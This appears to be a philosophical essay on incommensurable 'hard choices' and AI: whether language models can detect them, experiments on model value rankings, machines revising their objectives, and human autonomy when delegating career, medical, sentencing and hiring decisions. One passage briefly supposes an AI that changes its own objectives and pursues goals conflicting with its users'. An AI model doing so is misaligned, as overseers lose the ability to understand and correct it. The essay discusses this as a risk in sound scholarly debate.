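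A commenter on McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argued that incommensurability makes no difference to what anyone should do. If we are unsure whether two options are commensurable, the commenter reasoned, we should act as if they are, because only then would we have a reason to choose one over the other. But this assumption guides us only if we have some idea which option would be better. A machine that makes it may also hide from its user that she has a choice to make.

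It doesn't follow that a machine should stop whenever it recognises a hard choice. Wang thinks a self-driving car that kept handing decisions back to the driver would be dangerous, and that recognising hard choices matters more where decisions are slower and less frequent.

### Language models that call a choice hard

If someone asks an advanced language model whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, it can compare their prices and architecture and add that the choice is hard. Wang accepts this and criticises Chang and Goodman for not considering it, though Goodman wrote before the release of ChatGPT. Language models may therefore seem to have already solved the identification problem.

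Wang doubts that a language model can recognise when options are incommensurable. A model predicts what text is likely to come next, which he compares to playing the role of someone who is deciding. It has no wish to eat seafood in Lisbon or to save money. If it calls the choice hard, it is at best predicting how people would describe it, which he thinks is very different from weighing the objectives. He also doubts that a model could learn to predict this accurately. Records of what people chose don't show whether they found the options incommensurable, and most people have never learned to distinguish "neither is better" from "they are equal" or "I don't know". There are too few philosophers to label the examples instead, and they aren't representative of other people.

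The first of these reasons matters less than Wang suggests. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't understand fire. If a language model reliably predicted which choices people would judge incommensurable after careful thought, its warnings would be useful even if it had never weighed anything. Similarly, if a program books a flight and the passenger ends up in Lisbon, it doesn't matter to her whether the program was really choosing or only playing a role. The doubt about accuracy is more important, and researchers can investigate it.

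Some engineers train language models to follow a written list of principles, a method called constitutional AI. Wang says this doesn't help, because the engineers still settle the trade-offs during training, with a reward that combines the values into a single number. Spizzirri adds that an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states a conflict between two values. The model still has to respond to a request that it can't answer both helpfully and harmlessly.

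Most experiments force language models to choose one option, so they can't show whether a model would otherwise have said that neither was better. They do show how consistent the forced choices are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of moral violations and asked which was worse. They tested whether the answers were transitive, meaning that if a model judged violation A worse than B, and B worse than C, it also judged A worse than C.

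In 36 of 60 sets of comparisons, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking or changed where its answers failed to form one. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same moral ranking, but that ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

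This result counts against using a language model to rank moral values, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about hard choices. A person who thought that neither of two violations was worse, but had to name one, might name the first. She would then seem to change her mind whenever the order changed. A model could show the same pattern whether it had detected a hard choice and then picked by position or had detected nothing. Wasson and colleagues also tested the models without letting them reason before answering, and models sometimes reach different conclusions when allowed to reason first.

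Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report results that look closer to Wang's proposal. They asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. One model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the tasks, the answers were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise could explain, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted them better.

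A mixture of rankings can't be a sign that options are incommensurable, so these rankings shouldn't be assumed to be the permissible orderings that make a choice hard. The analysis also found mixtures in two factual tasks, with about four rankings in one model's comparisons of the half-lives of atoms and nearly five in another model's comparisons of city populations. Which of two cities has more people doesn't depend on anyone's values. The user also gets no warning of the mixture. In Wang's method, the machine runs the reward models together and reports their disagreement, but a person who asks a language model a question gets a single answer, which may reflect only one of the rankings.

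Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from training text written by millions of people with incompatible values. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) makes the more basic claim that values themselves are plural, incompatible and incommensurable, which makes it difficult for AI to model them comprehensively. If so, training a model to be more consistent might make it worse at representing values.

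Models can be much more consistent about money. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), their choices between investment portfolios rarely formed cycles, much like those of the rational agents in economics textbooks. But they sometimes favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or its position in a list. An investor who handed over such a choice would get a definite answer about how much risk to take, even if she found the options incommensurable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also warns that a model's judgments depend on how researchers ask for them, and recommends checking them against people's judgments.

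*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what an experiment on hard choices would need, because it includes questions that the given information doesn't settle, such as an item's rank when the list of preferences is incomplete. Completing the list would answer that question, but no further information would rank two incommensurable careers.

A better experiment would let models answer that neither option is better and that they aren't equal. Researchers could then improve one option slightly and ask again, presenting the options in both orders. A model that recognised hard choices should consistently prefer the improved option to the original, but still say that neither the improved option nor the alternative is better. It should answer differently about ties, such as two identical tins of beans. The examples would have to be new, because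 philosophers have published so many discussions of lawyers and clarinettists that a model could repeat the standard verdict. Even then, the model might give these answers because it doesn't know which option is better, and experiments on people have the same limitation.

McCay has proposed "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability". In the original Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a version for hard choices, judges could compare how the person and the machine reason about a choice between, say, justice and efficiency in a legal case. This would suit choices with no right answer, because the judges could assess the reasoning instead of the verdict. But a language model might pass by imitating how people write about such choices, and many people would do badly if tested on whether they could tell incommensurability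 from a tie.

McCay is more interested in whether machines can respond rationally to these conflicts than in whether they can label them. He suggests that a system that couldn't respond rationally might only ever be "super-ish", not truly superintelligent, even if it excelled at other intellectual tasks. Why this would be a weakness is unclear, because if neither option is better, a system that can't identify a better one hasn't missed anything. McCay must have in mind a further ability to settle the choice, which is Wang's resolution problem.

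### Whether a machine could revise its own objectives

According to Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice when deliberation changes the agent itself, so that it goes from having no preference to having one. Suppose someone choosing between law and music starts by accepting any weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6. After months of thought, she cares more about security and accepts only weights from 0.55 to 0.6. Law beats music at all of these weights, so the choice is no longer hard for her.

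A program could easily make the same change by deleting some of its reward models. Wang wouldn't count this as resolving the choice if the program deleted them at random or because an engineer told it which ones to delete. He claims that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives the way people change their desires. Some systems adjust their own rewards as they learn, but they follow higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. Wang accepts this limitation as a fact based on expert opinion and doesn't try to prove it.

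The contrast with people is less sharp than it may seem. A student whose parents raised him to be a doctor may later deliberate about leaving medicine, using habits of thought they gave him for their own purpose. That purpose doesn't show that the deliberation isn't his. Likewise, if a machine could examine its objectives, consider reasons for changing them and act on the result, the fact that engineers designed it to do this wouldn't clearly show that it hadn't deliberated.

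It is also difficult to say what the machine would be missing without first deciding what people do when they settle such choices. Tenenbaum's question about what could guide someone in deciding which option to commit to applies here too. If the person had a reason to accept only weights above 0.55, the lower weights may not have been permissible in the first place. Otherwise, her change of mind begins to look like the random deletion. On Raz's view, reasons don't fully explain why people take one eligible option over another, so it would be odd to fault a machine for a selection that reasons don't fully explain.

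The claim that machines can't resolve hard choices is easier to defend on Chang's view, because committing requires a will. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots have neither a will nor the kind of personal autonomy that others should respect. Similarly, Wang says that no existing AI responds to reasons at all, but he concludes from this that we shouldn't judge machines by a theory that defines hard choices in terms of reasons.

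Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that designers can't rid a robot of hard choices by making the commitment for it in advance. If they program it always to choose one kind of option over another, it faces no hard choice between those two, since its settings already rank them, but new hard choices will appear elsewhere. A robot that always puts music above law may still have no answer when the legal career improves slightly. Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that designers have the standing to commit anyone else, and compare them with someone who tries to make a committee's decision before it has met. Users could adjust the settings themselves, but they would run into new hard choices too. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, though it would then be less autonomous.

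Laitinen and Sahlgren end by asking whether a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. This may be fine for a single choice between permissible options, but it can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose a machine has the slightly better legal career and someone offers it the music career in exchange. It happens to use a weight of 0.4 and accepts. Later someone offers it the original, slightly worse legal career in exchange for the music career, and it happens to use 0.6 and accepts. Each exchange was permissible, but the machine has ended up with a career that is worse in both respects than the one it started with.

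To avoid this, a machine has to take some account of its earlier choices. It could keep a record of the options it has given up and refuse to exchange anything for a worse version of one of them. It doesn't have to remake itself, as Sartre's student might. The practical harm from arbitrary selection therefore gives engineers a reason to build machines with a memory, but only a weak reason to build machines that revise their own objectives.

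### Whether people should want this

Wang is undecided whether engineers should try to solve the resolution problem. An agent that can change its objectives might pursue goals that conflict with ours. It would need to change them only within limits, such as moving the weight it gives to security between 0.4 and 0.6, but Wang thinks it might be hard to distinguish this from wider freedom to change its objectives. People would also find it harder to understand why the system acted as it did if its objectives kept changing. And perhaps we should reserve some trade-offs between values for ourselves, however capable machines become.

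On the other side, some decisions may have to be made too quickly for a person and be too serious to leave to chance. Wang adds that if a machine decides at random, its internal states no longer explain what it did, so there is less basis for holding it accountable than there might be if it had resolved the choice by deliberating. Wang admits that most philosophers doubt that AI systems can be accountable for anything. Another weakness in the argument is that choosing at random doesn't usually excuse people. For example, a doctor who tossed a coin to decide which patient to treat would have to answer for doing so.

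### If machines could settle hard choices

Goodman writes that leaving certain hard choices to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". It would be possible if a future machine could examine its objectives, revise them for reasons and stand by the result. In that case, Goodman would have to rely on his other claim, that hard choices give people "the opportunity to decide who we are".

That claim would be no weaker, since the five premises never depended on what machines can't do. Suppose the machine deliberated about law and music on someone's behalf, came to care more about art, and enrolled her in a conservatoire. On Wang's definition the machine would have resolved the choice, but she would still have no preference. Any self-formation involved in settling the choice would have happened in the machine.

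## Whether a person can hand over the choice and stay autonomous

If a machine enrolled someone in a conservatoire without asking, that person would have an obvious complaint. But most people who let a machine choose for them would do so willingly, and some with relief. According to premise 5, they also lose something, because a process other than their own choosing has settled part of what they become.

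### Choosing not to choose

Many people would rather not choose their own health or retirement plans. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein 2014) explains that they may have little attention to spare, know that they lack information, or distrust their own biases, and that some would pay an institution they trust to choose for them. If the institution insists that they choose anyway, it overrides what they want, which Sunstein calls "choice-requiring paternalism". Someone who asks a machine to choose between law and music for her could make the same objection to anyone who told her to choose for herself, because delegating is how she has decided to run her life.

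That would be a fair complaint against a law banning such machines. But the five premises support only the conclusion that she has a reason to decide for herself, and people can have reasons to do things that nobody may force them to do. For example, a child with a good ear may have a reason to keep up the violin as an adult, but the law shouldn't force her to.

Sunstein thinks that whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on the burdens of deciding, such as time and worry, and the harm from errors. In Raz's example, both considerations favour delegating, because it spares the person months of agonising and, if neither career is better, a machine that selects either one makes no error. In the working-paper version, Sunstein adds that the value of learning, and of developing one's own preferences and values, may count in favour of choosing actively. This is close to premises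 3 and 4. Without this addition, his test would give people almost no reason to choose between incommensurable careers for themselves.

Delegation usually helps people carry out decisions they have already made. A traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight has decided that price matters most. Odysseus knew he wanted to get home when he had his crew tie him to the mast, and the ropes helped him do so. The person choosing between law and music has no comparable aim for the machine to serve. She wants a good career, but either would be one, so in delegating the decision she hands over the choice of what to aim at.

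A person who lets a machine choose between music and a more secure option still exercises autonomy in delegating, and her decision may reveal something about her, such as that she values peace of mind more than control. But it settles only what will make the choice. Even if the machine selects music, she hasn't taken a stand on whether art matters more to her than security. So she can delegate autonomously and still lose some self-formation. On Raz's ideal of being part author of one's life, the loss may be modest, since she chose the arrangement.

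### How much she hands over, and for how long

Someone who delegates a single choice between two careers can study both beforehand and make sure she would accept either, so she knows what she is agreeing to. If she delegates every decision about her work for the next twenty years, she can't know this, because she can't foresee the options. She can only give the machine rules and check how it applies them.

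Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* treats this kind of control as a reduced form of autonomy. The essay places technologies on a spectrum from those that augment people's judgment to those that replace it, such as an aircraft's autopilot. Pilots still know how to fly, and the people who run automated content moderation still write its rules and review some of its decisions. They lose autonomy when the machine acts but regain some of it through design and oversight.

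How much autonomy a person keeps when she hands a choice to a machine depends on the rules she gives it. Suppose she tells the machine to put artistic satisfaction first as long as she can pay the rent. She has taken a stand on art and security herself, and the machine only applies it. If she just tells it to find her something good, she has left every hard choice to the machine. So someone who writes a detailed rule for a whole class of decisions may keep more of her autonomy than someone who hands over one decision without instructions. She would still have to revisit the rule from time to time, because new hard choices would come up that it didn't settle.

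Delegating everything to a machine also raises a problem about consent. At first, a person judges the arrangement by tastes she already has. After ten years, the machine has chosen her work, her city and much of her company, and she judges the arrangement by tastes that come largely from those choices. She may still approve, but her approval is now weaker evidence that the arrangement suited the person who agreed to it. She may also be out of practice at making such judgments. Cosmos Institute warns that replacing human judgment could produce people who keep the status of autonomous individuals but lack the habits that autonomy requires.

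In *On Liberty*, Mill denies that people may sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free to give up freedom. A person who can dismiss the machine that chooses for her is not a slave. Kozlovski says that people who delegate their hard choices would become "the marionettes of an artificial master", which seems too strong when they can still dismiss the machine. The comparison fits better if they can no longer imagine deciding without it.

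A person who can dismiss the machine may still be unable to undo what it chose. If it enrolled her in a conservatoire in September, she could leave in October without losing much. Retraining after ten years as a musician would be much harder. A decision to have a child can't be undone, even if she can easily cancel the service that made it.

Her right to revoke the choice protects her against a career she comes to hate, but it doesn't give her both the relief of delegating and the benefits of deciding. If she seriously considers each year whether to stay in music, and stays, she is making the choice herself, with much of the worry she had hoped to avoid. If she never considers it, the right does little to make the career her own.

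### A machine that knows her well

Companies can increasingly use records of what people have bought to buy things for them before they ask. Sunstein calls this "predictive shopping" and found that most people reject it and prefer to choose actively. This only weakly supports premise 5, because people may just not want to pay for things they didn't order.

Letting a machine choose by predicting what the person would choose might be more appealing for a career decision. A machine that had read twenty years of someone's messages might predict her choice better than her parents could. If it chose a career in music for her because she would have chosen one herself, it's hard to see how it would have imposed anything on her.

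This seems right for some people. According to Floyd, Raz thinks what people ought to do depends largely on what they already care about. Suppose someone has turned down three promotions to keep her evenings free for rehearsals. A machine that found her a job in an orchestra would be acting on a commitment she had already made, and she would lose little by not making it again.

The harder case is someone whose preference doesn't exist until she chooses. There may still be a fact about what she would come to prefer, and a machine might predict it from how she thinks and whose opinions she listens to, just as a weather forecaster can predict a storm that hasn't formed yet.

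If her deliberation between music and law could go either way, there may still be no fact about which she would choose. Imagine that the machine simulates her deliberation 100 times, varying only small details such as which friend she phones first. She chooses music in 60 simulations and law in 40. The machine can truthfully tell her that she would probably choose music, but not that she would choose it, just as no one can truthfully say that a coin they never tossed would have landed heads. If the machine enrols her in the conservatoire anyway, it is following a statistical tendency, and calling this "her choice" would be misleading.

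Researchers could test such a machine by having it secretly predict the choices of people who then decided for themselves. Only its score for people who were really torn would bear on hard choices, because an overall score of 90 per cent might come mostly from people who had been leaning one way all along.

Suppose that all 100 simulations end in music and the machine is right. She still hasn't chosen, just as a voter hasn't voted until she casts a ballot, even if a polling company knows exactly how she would vote. Kozlovski says that people are like detectives looking for the best answer in ordinary decisions, but like authors in hard choices. If a program produced a novelist's next chapter word for word as she would have written it, she still would not have written it, even though her readers would lose nothing.

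If choosing only expresses a person's character, it hardly matters whether she makes the choice herself, and the objection that her choice could be predicted largely succeeds. If choosing partly constitutes what she stands for, predicting her choice cannot replace making it, just as forecasting a vote cannot replace holding one.

If choosing changes her tastes and a computer's choice doesn't, as the holiday experiments weakly suggest, a machine could correctly predict that she would choose music and grow fonder of it as a result, but then prevent that added fondness by choosing for her. She would end up in the career she would have chosen, but a little less attached to it. After ten years, the difference might be too small to notice.

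### Sparing people the burden

Some choices are so painful that people would be glad to have anyone else make them. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that machines can sometimes help. He calls a choice tragic when moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them, so the person has to sacrifice one. Drawing on the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, he says such a choice leaves a moral remainder, roughly a claim on the person that persists after she has acted against it.

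Danaher explains this by contrasting beliefs with desires. If he believes he got married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday, he gives up the old belief completely. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York, and goes to Aruba, his desire for New York remains as regret. Obligations persist in the same way. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels that she owed the other help.

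Danaher says that incommensurate values are one source of tragedy, because satisfying one value doesn't cancel the claim of another. But not every incommensurable choice is tragic, as the choice between a weekend in Lisbon and one in Barcelona shows. A doctor who saves five patients instead of one may still be haunted by the one, so a choice can also be tragic when one option is better. Sartre's student seems to face both difficulties. Danaher adds that it may be enough for values to seem irreconcilable to the person choosing, so his case for machines could still hold even if epistemicism were true.

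Danaher describes three ways of coping with a moral conflict. People may deny the conflict, like someone who worries about the climate but avoids thinking about it when she flies. They may decide for themselves and accept the consequences, which develops their moral agency but can bring guilt and unfair blame. Or they may delegate. Delegating to other people can simply move the distress elsewhere, as happens with Facebook's content moderators, who spare users traumatising material by looking at it themselves. Danaher assumes that present-day machines don't suffer this distress, but he thinks they can relieve people fully only if we also accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the result. He welcomes some of these "responsibility gaps", which most writers on AI want to close.

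Danaher warns that people who delegate too readily to get this relief may let their moral "muscles" atrophy, and he would allow delegation only to reliable systems that engage with the trade-offs. He also considers whether a lottery would do just as well, as when three sailors on a sinking raft draw lots. He replies that a machine, unlike a lottery, can weigh many considerations. That is an advantage when some options are worse than others. But weighing can't settle a choice between incommensurable options, so the machine's last step may be no more reasoned than drawing lots.

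Another objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for what follows. Danaher discusses hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget, and replies that delegating a tragic choice can be blameless even where making it might not be. This reply may work for officials who decide for others, but it offers little comfort to Sartre's student. If he went to war because of a machine's decision, his mother could ask why he had let a machine decide whether to leave her, and he might find that harder to answer than why he had gone.

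Much of the burden that Danaher describes is excessive blame, and losing that would harm nobody's character. But other people could remove it by blaming less, without any machine. Regret is harder to remove. Someone whom a machine sent to Aruba could still wish she had seen New York, though she would escape the thought that she gave up one for the other. For the student, that thought may be both the most painful part of the choice and the part that shapes him. If he decides to leave his mother, he has to ask himself what could have been worth leaving her for, a question he can more easily avoid if a machine decides.

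One of Danaher's suggestions sharpens this conflict. Critics point out that programming a machine can make trade-offs more explicit, which would increase the burden on its users. He answers that engineers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing values, and that this opacity is sometimes a benefit. In decisions about a person's own life, the relief doesn't seem worth the opacity. Tenenbaum's Mary needs to know what she is retiring for, and an opaque machine would spare her the worry by hiding that from her.

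People don't always grow by making agonizing decisions, and some break down under them. A person who is exhausted or grieving may have good reason to let something else decide, and the five premises allow this. But the hardest choices to bear are often the ones that shape people most, so the reasons for and against delegating tend to be strong in the same cases.

### Raz on following an authority

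Raz's theory of authority can be used to test when people should defer. Danaher illustrates it with two farmers who both want to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They follow an arbitrator's verdict instead of their own views. She would not help them by only telling them to divide the field fairly, because they already want to do that.

Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. The philosophical anarchist Robert Wolff held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets this claim against Raz's theory. Raz's answer, which he calls the service conception of authority, relies on two main conditions.

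- **The normal justification thesis.** The person would act better on the reasons she already has by letting the authority's directives guide her than by not doing so.
- **The independence condition.** On the matter in question, it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself without the authority.

A pharmacist's instructions about a dose meet both conditions. The patient is more likely to take the right amount if she follows them, and getting the dose right matters more than working it out herself. She also remains autonomous in a way that answers Wolff, because she used her own judgment to recognise that the pharmacist knows better. A matchmaker's instructions might meet only the first condition, the normal justification thesis. Someone could have a happier marriage by following them and still have good reason to choose her husband herself.

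Raz developed the theory mainly for authorities that claim to impose duties, such as governments and courts. A machine that someone uses to choose her career is more like an employee, but the same two conditions are still a sensible test of whether she should treat its choice as settling the matter.

A person choosing between incommensurable careers has little reason, under the normal justification thesis, to let a machine choose for her. If neither law nor music is better, she acts on her reasons just as well by choosing either one herself as by following the machine. This also weakens the reply to Wolff, because she can't defend her deference by saying that the machine knows best. But if epistemicism is true, one career is better, and a machine that could identify it would satisfy the thesis.

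A machine could still help her act on her reasons in other ways. It could rule out careers that are worse than both, or point out a fact she had missed. It could also make a decision when one is needed. The arbitrator's verdict ends the farmers' dispute even though there may be several fair ways to divide the field, none of them best. Similarly, if she hesitates between law school and the conservatoire until both deadlines have passed, she gets neither. A machine that selected one on the last day would have helped her, even without any information about which was better.

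Raz's independence condition allows for people to decide some matters for themselves. Doing so usually risks error. A patient who calculates her own dose may get it wrong, so deciding for herself would have to be worth that risk. Someone choosing between two incommensurable careers runs no such risk, so even a modest value in deciding for herself would be enough to defeat the argument that she should defer to a machine because it is more accurate.

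But incommensurability doesn't supply that value. The traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona can't choose wrongly either, and she has little reason to insist on choosing. To establish the exception, a defender of the argument has to add premises 3 and 4, or something like them: that settling this choice helps to form the person, and that it is good for her to form herself in this way. The value must also come from settling the choice itself, because someone choosing between two careers can understand both, work hard at the one she enters, and leave it if she hates it, even if a machine selected it. And she should keep the decision, all things considered, only if this value outweighs the time, worry and regret that deciding may involve even when she can't make a mistake.

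There may be no common scale for that comparison. Danaher notes that the choice between delegating a tragic decision and making it oneself can also be tragic, which he calls a "meta-tragedy". Someone torn between peace of mind and choosing her own career may likewise find that neither is better. Whether to delegate would then be an important choice between incommensurable options, and the five premises would give her a reason to make that choice herself, even if she then let a machine select the career. A service that detected her distress and took over unasked would have decided for her both whether to delegate and which career to pursue.

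## Decisions made on behalf of other people

Someone who lets a machine choose her career is deciding about her own life, but many decisions that institutions automate are about other people. Judges sentence defendants, employers reject applicants, and engineers write rules for patients. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) states the argument in nearly the form of the five premises, but doesn't restrict it to choices about the chooser's own life. He next asks how to balance the autonomy of the people who decide against the demand for consistency in public decisions.

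### The judge's character and the burglar's sentence

Suppose a judge must choose between sentencing a burglar to six months in prison and two years of unpaid community work. Prison would reflect the seriousness of the crime, while community work would let him keep his job and support his children. She thinks neither sentence is more just, and taking a week off the prison term wouldn't change her mind. If she makes the choice herself, she may commit herself to mercy or to severity, and this may affect how she approaches later cases.

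None of this would be a good reason to offer the burglar. Someone who chooses her own career forms herself and lives with the result, but when a judge forms herself by choosing a sentence, the burglar has to serve it. Letting officials form themselves is a poor reason to expose other people to their will, and it looks even worse under Raz's ideal of autonomy, which includes freedom from coercion.

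Options are better or worse only in some respect. The two sentences are incommensurable as ways of doing justice, but prison may be clearly worse for the burglar's own life. So the person choosing may face a hard choice even when the person affected would have no difficulty choosing. A defender of the argument might reply that the burglar has no complaint, because both sentences were permissible, but this doesn't address the harm to the burglar's own life.

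The defender could also argue, drawing on Mill, that judges become better by struggling with hard cases. This is a more respectable reason, since later defendants would benefit. But it rests on the quality of future sentences, so it would fail if a machine reliably produced better ones.

The objection shows that if a human should sentence the burglar, the reason can't be that sentencing benefits the judge. This doesn't establish that a machine should do the sentencing.

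### Giving the choice back

One way to extend the argument is to return the choice to the person it affects. Suppose a man has a slow-growing cancer. An operation would probably remove it but could have lasting side effects, while regular monitoring would avoid the operation but leave him living with the worry. If neither option is better for him, the five premises apply much as they do to a choice of career. Tasioulas suggests that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer, so it hardly matters whether a doctor or an AI tool makes the diagnosis. A hospital could use a machine to find the tumour and estimate the risks, and still leave the choice of treatment to the patient.

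This keeps the argument intact, but the argument then applies to decisions by doctors as much as to decisions by machines. A surgeon who decides on the operation without asking the patient takes away the same thing a program would. "Keep the decision with humans" is therefore too loose, because the argument supports keeping the decision with the patient.

The argument that people form themselves by choosing also covers only some decisions. An unconscious patient can't form himself by choosing, whoever decides for him. His wife may know what he cares about, but that only helps her choose accurately, and a program might conceivably know it better. Other decisions can't be handed back to the person affected because too many other people have a stake in them. A defendant can't choose his own sentence, and an applicant can't appoint herself. If each patient waiting for a liver could write the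 rule for distributing livers, many would put themselves first.

### A country's character

For decisions like these, a defender might treat the whole community as the chooser. Kozlovski applies his version of the argument to a society deciding whether to favour the worst off. Similarly, a country that sends livers to the sickest patients, however far away they live, arguably makes itself a country that puts equal access ahead of efficiency. This is fairly plausible if choices partly constitute what the chooser stands for, because the laws a country passes are part of what it stands for.

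It is harder to say why this kind of self-formation would be valuable. Premise 4 is about people leading their own lives, and a country has no life to lead, so the self-formation would have to be valuable to its citizens. But one voter among 50 million does very little to form the country's character, and those who voted the other way have it formed against their wishes. The objection to the judge then applies to the majority. If a patient dies because a liver went to someone 500 miles away, it would not comfort her family to hear that the voters had wanted to become a more egalitarian nation. The voters would do better to explain why the rule was fair.

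In practice, the community often doesn't choose. Tasioulas observes that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites decide which values go into AI systems, often with little democratic control. If six engineers set the weights in a program, humans have made the decision, but the country has not shaped its own character by choosing.

So the extension works only if citizens have a real part in the decision and the losing side has some reason to accept the result. Theories of democracy are meant to provide both. But they are mostly about how citizens should treat one another, and their arguments depend little on the character that the country ends up with.

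### Participation and procedure

Tasioulas argues that people rightly care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself, and that well-being consists in taking part successfully in worthwhile activities. A government that put a happiness drug in the water supply would make people feel good without their taking part in anything. Political participation can improve decisions, but he thinks it also affirms that citizens are free and equal members of their community.

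His main example is the criminal court. Even if a robot judge's sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human's, he thinks they would appear to sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law. The robot doesn't share in human solidarity, and nobody could hold it accountable the way they could a human judge. Its reasoning might also be so unlike ours that the defendant couldn't recognise the explanation as a reason to imprison him.

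Reciprocity is a much better answer to the burglar than the judge's self-formation, because it gives him something. A person who lives under the same law, and who could in principle be in his position, has to look at what he did and justify the sentence to him. He may not think this is worth an extra month in prison. Reciprocity may also require less than Tasioulas supposes. If elected legislators wrote a detailed sentencing rule and a machine only applied it, fellow citizens would still have decided how to punish burglars, though none of them would have considered this burglar's case.

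This is a different argument, however. Tasioulas says that the case for giving humans the final authority can be made even if every decision has a single correct answer, so it doesn't need premise 1 or the premises about taste and character. The beneficiary is also different, because the value now lies in how the defendant and his fellow citizens stand to one another. An epistemicist could accept all of this, and so could someone who thought that choosing had no effect on a judge's character.

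Incommensurability still adds to the case for public participation. If one sentencing policy were better than the rest and experts could identify it, they would have a claim to decide, because on Raz's theory of authority people should sometimes defer to those who can help them act on their reasons. If several policies are incommensurable, experts can rule out the bad ones but can't identify a best one, so this justification for leaving the public out no longer applies. Tasioulas warns against turning political judgments into technical questions, which in these cases would be undemocratic and would also misrepresent the decision.

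But although this is a reason not to leave the last step to experts, it isn't yet a reason to keep it from machines. Citizens could vote to let a program select one of the acceptable policies at random. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their parliamentarians with AI. If they voted for this and won, they would have taken part in that decision but would take part in fewer decisions afterwards.

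### Two fair shortlists

Hiring shows how difficult it can be to establish that a public choice is between incommensurable options. Goodman imagines engineers who are designing a program to recommend job candidates and want it to treat men and women fairly. He cites a survey of more than twenty-one definitions of fairness in machine learning. One of them, equal opportunity, requires that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of a recommendation. Another, demographic parity, requires that men and women have the same chance overall. ("Parity" here has nothing to do with Chang's fourth relation.)

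Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the firm wants to fill a shortlist of 60 with qualified people.

| Rule | Men and women shortlisted | Qualified men and women who get a place | All men and women who get a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 40 and 20 | 67% and 67% | 40% and 20% |
| Demographic parity | 30 and 30 | 50% and 100% | 30% and 30% |

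Each list satisfies one definition and violates the other. The firm could satisfy both by shortlisting 30 qualified men, 15 qualified women and 15 unqualified women, but it would then turn away 15 qualified women to make room for the unqualified ones. So the two definitions conflict here only because the firm also wants its shortlist to be accurate. The conflict also depends on who applied. If 45 of the men and 45 of the women had been qualified, a list of 30 qualified men and 30 qualified women would have satisfied both definitions with no loss of accuracy.

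Goodman reports a more general result by Kleinberg and colleagues, who examined three fairness conditions. One is that a program's predictions should be equally trustworthy for each group. If it predicts that a certain percentage of women are good candidates, for example, that percentage should actually be good candidates. They concluded that the three conditions are in general incompatible, even if they only have to be met approximately. Goodman infers that choosing a measure of fairness is a hard choice, because some of the definitions are on a par.

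The mathematics shows that the firm can't have everything it wants, but one rule may still be better than the other in a particular case. If fewer women count as qualified because the firm's test rewards experience in a trade that used to exclude them, demographic parity looks fairer. But suppose the qualification is a pilot's licence and the firm has 80 places. Demographic parity would then put 40 women on the list, ten of them without a licence, and few people would think that an improvement.

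Goodman's second argument is that fairness is an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie used this phrase for concepts that people keep disputing, with respectable arguments on each side and no prospect of a proof. Goodman contrasts this with the dispute about whether vaccines cause autism, in which one side is misinformed. But one side can be right even when a dispute is respectable and endless. Many philosophical disputes seem to be like that, including the one about epistemicism.

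To show that the two rules are incommensurable, Goodman would need to argue that, for a particular firm and its applicants, neither rule's list is fairer, and then test a small improvement to one list. For example, the firm might correct a minor clerical error that had made the demographic-parity list slightly less fair. If the corrected list was still no fairer than the equal-opportunity list, the original two weren't equally fair. Some hiring decisions would probably pass this test, but that wouldn't show whether the rules were on a par or the word "fairer" was just vague.

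Even then, Goodman's conclusion is narrow. He lets an AI system apply the definition once people have committed themselves to it, so a machine could draw up every shortlist. He also claims that hard choices let us decide who we are, but that would be an odd reason for the commitment to give an applicant whom the firm has rejected. He is more persuasive about drifting, where he quotes Hannah Arendt, who thought that the true moral issue about the Nazi period lay with people who went along without conviction. An employer who accepts whatever definition came with the software is also at fault, though far less seriously. That fault seems to be carelessness about other people's prospects, not a missed chance to form the employer's character.

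### Hard choices among many parties

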